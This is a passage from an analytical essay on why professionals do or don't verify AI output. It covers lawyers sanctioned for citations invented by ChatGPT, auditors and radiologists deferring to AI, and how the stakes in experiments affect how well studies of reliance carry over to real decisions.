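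The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge ordered copies. Schwartz checked only by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. He and a colleague then gave the court judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

Schwartz told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. Judges have since become less willing to accept that excuse. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge rejected ignorance as an excuse, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Law360's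 *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients in a dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs after he used fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings.

Training and a direct warning don't always lead people to check AI output properly. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When the lawyer learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

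Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions. It listed 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill. That is an increase of about five cases a day. The number may be rising because lawyers are using AI more, because opponents are looking harder for mistakes, or because Charlotin is finding older decisions.

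The example of even one of these lawyers proves that the threat of a serious personal loss doesn't guarantee checking. But the database doesn't measure how common the failure is. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and filings in which a lawyer caught the error first. It also includes people who represent themselves, so it isn't a count of lawyers.

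Two imaginary legal systems show how much this matters. In both, 10% of AI-assisted filings contain an invented case before anyone checks, every check finds it, and courts notice half of the invented cases that remain. The database lists 2,000 filings from each system. If lawyers in the first system made 100,000 AI-assisted filings, they must have checked 60% of them. If lawyers in the second made a million, they must have checked 96%.

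### Why a lawyer would skip a two-minute check

Finding out whether a case exists is usually quick. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and the search takes two minutes, the check costs her $10. If the fine for citing an invented case is $3,000 and the court has a 50% chance of noticing, her expected loss from citing one is $1,500. Assuming the search always reveals an invented case, it is worth making whenever she thinks the chance of one is above about 1 in 150. The damage to her reputation and her client would lower that threshold.

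AI tools have made errors far more often than that. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues which found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve legal documents before answering. Not all of these errors are invented cases, and newer tools may do better. Lawyers who skipped the check probably thought the tool was almost never wrong, assumed somebody else had checked, or never considered the possibility of an error. It seems unlikely that many weighed the risk and sensibly decided to save two minutes. If the possibility of an error never occurred to them, that fits the view that a fluent answer removes the doubt that would prompt a check.

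Checking whether a real case supports an argument takes longer, because the lawyer has to read the case. At half an hour per case, the check costs $150, and on the same assumptions it is worth the money only if the chance of an error is above 10%. A lawyer who thinks only about fines might therefore confirm that every case exists but still misdescribe several of them.

### Auditors and office workers

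Auditors judge whether a company's accounts can be trusted, and investors can lose money if that judgment is wrong. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence from either their firm's AI system or a human specialist that contradicted a company's estimate of a complex figure. Auditors proposed smaller corrections to the estimate when the evidence came from the AI, especially if the company had based its estimate on relatively objective data.

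In an invented example, a bank expects to lose £10 million on bad loans when the true figure is £14 million. If an auditor raises the estimate by £3 million on a specialist's advice but by only £2 million on the same advice from an AI, the accounts understate the losses by £2 million with the AI instead of £1 million with the specialist. The experiment measured how far auditors relied on the evidence, not whether they checked it, and the auditors risked no money of their own.

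The result fits the view that people prefer human advice on serious questions, but blame may also help explain it. An auditor who proposes a correction has to defend it to a client who won't like it, and may find it easier to cite a specialist than software. The managers who forecast sales of walking frames seem to have found the same.

Many other people use AI at work, for tasks ranging from routine emails to contracts. *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that barely any workers verify the information AI gives them. An overall figure like this doesn't show whether workers check more when the stakes are higher. Someone who uses AI mainly to reword emails may have little reason to check, but might still be careful with a contract.

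### What competes with stakes

Professionals often have too little time to check. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI. Clinicians with the tool therefore had hardly any extra time to read and assess its advice, unless the AI saved them time elsewhere. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility for its errors.

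A heavy workload can also cancel the effect of higher stakes. A doctor could spend five minutes looking up an AI's recommendation, or use the time to examine the next patient more thoroughly. If the check would prevent harm worth £20 on average and the longer examination £30, she should skip the check. If every patient's illness were ten times as serious, the figures would be £200 and £300, and she should still skip it, because the loss L and the cost c in the checking rule would have risen together. People whose work is always serious may therefore check no more often than people whose work is usually trivial, even if both groups use their time sensibly.

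People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among radiologists who reviewed mammograms that an AI had already marked. The radiologists rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless lumps, which are presumably harder to tell from cancer.

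Sossavi and colleagues also had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had marked them. After accounting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. The second readers seem to have been more willing to correct a machine than a colleague, though the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. The women's care didn't depend on these readings, so mistakes had few consequences for the radiologists.

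Overall, the second readers corrected about 48% of the first readers' errors. A second check can do harm if it makes the first person careless. Someone who catches 80% of errors alone misses 20%. If she and a colleague rely on each other and each catches only half, together they miss 25%, assuming their mistakes are independent. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, who trusted ChatGPT, so neither did a useful check, though both were responsible. Veeva's registry entry for the Pakistani trial lists this spreading of responsibility, along with fatigue in long shifts, as a suspected cause of automation bias, but the trial didn't vary either factor.

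Most of the loss from an unchecked AI answer often falls on somebody other than the professional who used it. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a case in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony. The lawyer paid a fine, but the client was appealing against a murder conviction. Opponents and courts also lose time and money searching for cases that don't exist. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the invented material, because they were right about the law. A lawyer who expects that may see even less reason to check.

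These causes probably matter to different degrees in different jobs. A lawyer can look up a citation with so little time and effort that these alone are a poor explanation for skipping the check, and misplaced trust in the tool or a colleague is a better one. Checking is harder for doctors, who may read the evidence and still miss the error, or may have to take the time from another patient. Larger penalties would help little if the person never suspects a mistake or can't recognise one.

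UNC Law Library reports that Florida has changed its court rules so that people who file documents must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A lawyer who follows the rule has to look up each case whether or not she trusts the AI. She would still have to read the cases to find out whether they support her argument.

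## Whether low-stakes experiments mislead about consequential use

A lawyer who cites an invented case can lose a client, but most people in experiments on AI advice could lose only a small bonus. Someone with ten cents at stake has little reason to spend a minute checking an answer. These experiments may therefore exaggerate how much people rely on AI when a mistake would seriously hurt them.

Low-stakes experiments may also exaggerate how much people check. The AI often makes far more mistakes than an ordinary chatbot, and participants know that researchers will see what they do and have set aside time for the task. The same experiment can have some features that increase checking and others that reduce it, and these effects may not cancel out.

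### Small payments

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews how researchers pay crowdworkers (people who do small online jobs) in experiments where they make decisions with AI. It covers 97 papers from a search that ended in November 2023. Of these, 83 mentioned a basic fee, 52 a bonus and 47 both, which leaves 36 with only a basic fee. (*Incentive-Tuning* gives this last figure as 41, which doesn't fit its other totals.) Eight papers didn't mention payment.

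People paid a flat fee lose no money by being wrong, and they earn more per hour by finishing quickly. If a task pays $5 and normally takes ten minutes, spending another ten minutes checking cuts earnings from $30 an hour to $15. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), crowdworkers who judged the sentiment of short texts with AI advice spent only about 5–8 seconds on each.

Bonuses give people more reason to be careful, but payment schemes vary a lot. One study in the review paid 5 cents for each correct answer, while another paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% right. Under the second scheme, someone sure of passing 65% earns nothing more by checking further answers. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts, and only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how payment might have affected the results.

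Kaur and colleagues advise researchers to decide what the payment is meant to achieve, try it in a pilot study, and ask participants afterwards whether it motivated them. They also consider paying extra for right answers when the AI is wrong, but decide against it for a study measuring reliance because it would encourage the behaviour the researchers want to observe.

Low pay probably makes experiments understate how much people check AI answers when the consequences are serious. It may have less effect on how many errors they catch, since the students in Nairobi with a month's income at stake spent longer on every kind of problem but did clearly better on only one.

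### Frequent errors

A high error rate has the opposite effect, because it makes a check worth more. By the rule given earlier, if a mistake would cost 50p and the AI is wrong half the time, a check that always works is worth 25p. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, a mistake would have to cost £12.50 for the check to be worth the same.

| How often the AI is wrong | Loss that makes a check worth 25p |
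|---|---|
| 50% | £0.50 |
| 20% | £1.25 |
| 10% | £2.50 |
| 2% | £12.50 |
| 0.1% | £250 |

So an experiment with 50p at stake can give people as much reason to check as an everyday question with £12.50 at stake. This only partly justifies small payments, because a wrong answer about the tablets could easily do the man more than £12.50 worth of harm, and many experiments paid far less than 50p an answer.

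The calculation also assumes that people know the error rate, but frequent errors lead to more checking only if people notice them. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which people who had seen a system make errors during training later checked its output more. Reliable automation can have the opposite effect and lead people to accept bad advice, as Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). About a third of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, whose error rate researchers can set.

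Rare errors may also be harder to catch even when people look for them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern among radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, so that about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

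In the study by Evans and colleagues, the radiologists were worse at finding cancer when they thought real patients depended on them, so higher stakes evidently didn't make up for the rarity of the disease. But the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways too. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists performed better overall in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in a laboratory. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because overall performance also depends on false alarms. Evans and colleagues found somewhat fewer of these in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), though the difference could be chance.

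Neither study tested AI advice, but looking for one wrong answer among fifty is similar to looking for a rare cancer. Experiments with frequent errors therefore probably overstate how many errors people would catch in ordinary use.

### Expertise and access to sources

Experiments often give laypeople a professional's task. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of such studies, notes that researchers sometimes use laypeople in place of judges or radiologists for practical reasons. According to *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), novices often depend heavily on AI advice, while experts tend to dismiss it even when it would help. If so, experiments with laypeople overstate how often professionals accept wrong advice and understate how often they reject good advice. This matters less for predicting what the man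 with the tablets will do, since he is a layperson.

Professionals don't always scrutinise AI output. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did a data-analysis task with an AI agent while thinking aloud. The experts questioned what it produced, whereas the novices pasted and accepted it. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) draws on more than 100 hours of records from 18 clinicians who marked and labelled passages with the help of automated suggestions. They noticed when the suggested labels were inadequate, but when the system filled in all the annotations beforehand, they added fewer of their own and afterwards believed they had been thorough.

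Some experiments also forbid the outside checking that a careful person would do at home. Jones and colleagues told students not to use Google or textbooks, and in one experiment excluded a student who admitted using outside sources. Their results probably overstate how often a chatbot would persuade people who could look up the answer. Putting a search button beside every answer has the opposite effect, and participants may also take the button as a sign that the researchers expect them to check.

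### Feedback, time and accountability

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, quick feedback made students much less likely to follow a bad chatbot, though 67% of the time they still followed one with a perfect record. People rarely get such feedback in everyday life, so they probably learn to distrust a bad adviser more slowly there than in experiments that provide it.

Time pressure in an experiment depends on who is taking part. Crowdworkers may hurry to get to another paid job, much as a doctor may hurry because another patient is waiting. A volunteer who has booked an hour in a laboratory has less reason to hurry, and so may check more than either.

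Accountability, too, can distort results in either direction. Participants may be more careful because researchers are watching, but they won't have to defend their answers to a client or a court. An experiment could therefore overstate how much people check when they use a chatbot in private, and understate how much professionals check when they have to justify their work.

Finally, in experiments the researcher usually chooses the question. A woman who asks a chatbot about her own illness should be more likely to check the answer than a participant given a question about a stranger, because she cares about the answer and may know facts about herself that reveal a mistake. But she also chose to ask a chatbot, perhaps because she trusts it or wants a quick answer, and either could make her check less. Experiments, by contrast, show AI answers to people who would never have asked for them.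 This is only an inference, and it leaves unclear whether experiments overstate or understate how much people check.

### Predicting the AI's answer instead of making a decision

A small change in the task can reverse a result. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers pictures of meals and a simulated AI's explanations of how it judged their fat content. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, which is a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for a real decision. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

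Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds and said which AI they preferred.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the AI that listed ingredients | 38% | 63% |

People who judged the meals also trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but when the AI was wrong, they got more answers right if it showed similar meals (63%) than if it listed ingredients (48%). The prediction task did not reveal this difference, because people did equally well at it with both kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can ignore it when they make their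 own.

In a third study, 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred similar meals, as most people in the prediction task had. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. The same could be true of the experts who questioned an AI agent's output while thinking aloud.

Both main experiments used crowdworkers and neither varied the stakes, so they don't compare the laboratory with practice. But if a result can change between two simple tasks that use the same pictures, it could easily change between a simple task and a serious decision.

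### The same fraud analysts in two experiments

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a more realistic experiment. Three professional analysts looked for fraud among an online retailer's past orders, with and without a computer model's risk score. The same analysts had taken part in an earlier, less realistic experiment.

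| | Earlier experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, as in normal work |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of success | Accuracy | Money lost through mistakes |
| Effect of the score on accuracy | Much lower | Higher (82.2%, up from 76.6%) |
| Effect of adding explanations | Recovered much of the lost accuracy | No clear change |

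In the later experiment, the score made analysts more accurate but saved little money. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted approving a fraudulent $100 order as a $300 loss, because it could lead to surcharges, penalties and more fraud, and declining a genuine $100 order as an $80 loss. The score mainly kept analysts from declining genuine orders, the less expensive mistake, so losses fell only from 9.5% to 8.9% of possible revenue, a difference that could be due to chance.

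Referring an order to a senior analyst is a form of checking, but the earlier experiment did not offer that option. In the later one, analysts referred 5.9% of orders when they did not have the score and 2.2% when they did. An experiment that offers only "approve" and "decline" would miss this difference.

With only three analysts and several differences between the experiments, it is impossible to tell which difference changed the results. The analysts always worked without the score first, so practice may have helped them later. Because they were judging past orders, their mistakes cost the retailer nothing.

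### A study that could answer the question

A better experiment would show the cost of a mistake beside each question and assign that cost at random. A mistake on the same question might cost one person £1, another £10 and a third £40, and everyone would see all three amounts over 50 questions. Johnson set one level of stakes for the whole task and mentions this as a limitation.

The AI would need a realistic error rate, say 2%. If a check always works and takes 10p worth of effort, it is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than £5, so the three amounts fall on both sides of that threshold. Participants could start with £50 and lose the stated amount for each wrong answer. Someone who copied every AI answer would make one mistake on average and lose about £17. If everybody did that, 1,000 people would take home roughly £33,000 in total.

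The researchers would log every search and source visit to see whether people check the answers that need it, as well as how often they check. Villavicencio and colleagues did this and compared the AI's right answers with its wrong ones. With one version of the chatbot that displayed uncertainty, people did about twice as many web searches when it was wrong as when it was right, but with plain answers there was no clear difference.

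The researchers would also need to record how often people think the AI is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants who had noticed errors estimated the error rate. The average estimate was 24.4% among those who had received information about errors and 20.5% among those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking this before the task could make people suspicious, so researchers could ask half of the participants at the start and everyone at the end. Announcing the AI's accuracy may not help people use it better. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports no advantage from announcing it when people matched faces.

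An experiment could separate the effects of money and feedback, which Shaw and Nave combined. All participants would be offered the same payments, but only half would learn the right answer after each question.

Such an experiment would be difficult because so few answers would be wrong. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 people answering 50 questions each would see only 1,000 errors in all. At a 50% error rate, 40 people would see as many. If the errors fell at random, about 36% of participants wouldn't see any. Splitting the 1,000 errors across three amounts and two feedback groups would leave about 167 for each combination. The experiment could then reliably detect a difference between two combinations in how often people followed wrong answers only if that difference were at least about 15 percentage points.

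Checking is easier to measure than catching errors, because people can check right answers too. Each combination would include more than 8,000 answers that a person could check, so the experiment could show fairly precisely whether people check more when more is at stake. It would need many more participants to show whether the extra checks catch errors.

Losing £40 is still not like losing one's health or a client. To study professionals, researchers could adapt the method that Evans and colleagues used in the breast-screening clinic. If the workers consented in advance, researchers could add a few fictitious cases with wrong AI answers to the normal workload and intercept the results before anybody acted on them. The workers would face their usual deadlines and believe that the cases were real. However, collecting enough errors could take months.

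### Which results are likely to transfer

The direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over from experiments to real decisions. People will probably still find it easier to reject a wrong answer when the mistake is obvious, and be more likely to check when they have reason to expect mistakes. Wrong advice has misled students, crowdworkers and doctors, so it probably misleads people in practice too.

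An effect found in an experiment may even reverse if the conditions are different enough. For example, feedback made people more cautious in experiments where the chatbot was often wrong. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, feedback will mostly reassure people, and they may check less.

Rates of reliance are much less likely to transfer to consequential use, because they depend on the questions, errors and payments that researchers choose. In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants followed about 80% of the wrong answers they saw, but these were tempting answers to trick puzzles. That figure is a poor guide to how often people would accept a wrong answer about taking tablets.

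The rate of overreliance, or the share of an AI's wrong answers that people follow, is also a poor guide to the number of mistakes. Suppose people follow 60% of wrong answers when an AI is wrong half the time, so they accept 30 wrong answers for every 100 answers they see. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, they may become less watchful and follow 80% of its wrong answers, but they accept only 1.6 for every 100 answers.

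In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even the most experienced radiologists were right in fewer than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. Yet *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial results don't show how often the radiologists checked the AI or followed its mistakes, but someone predicting the trial's outcome from the experiment's error rates would probably have expected AI to do harm.
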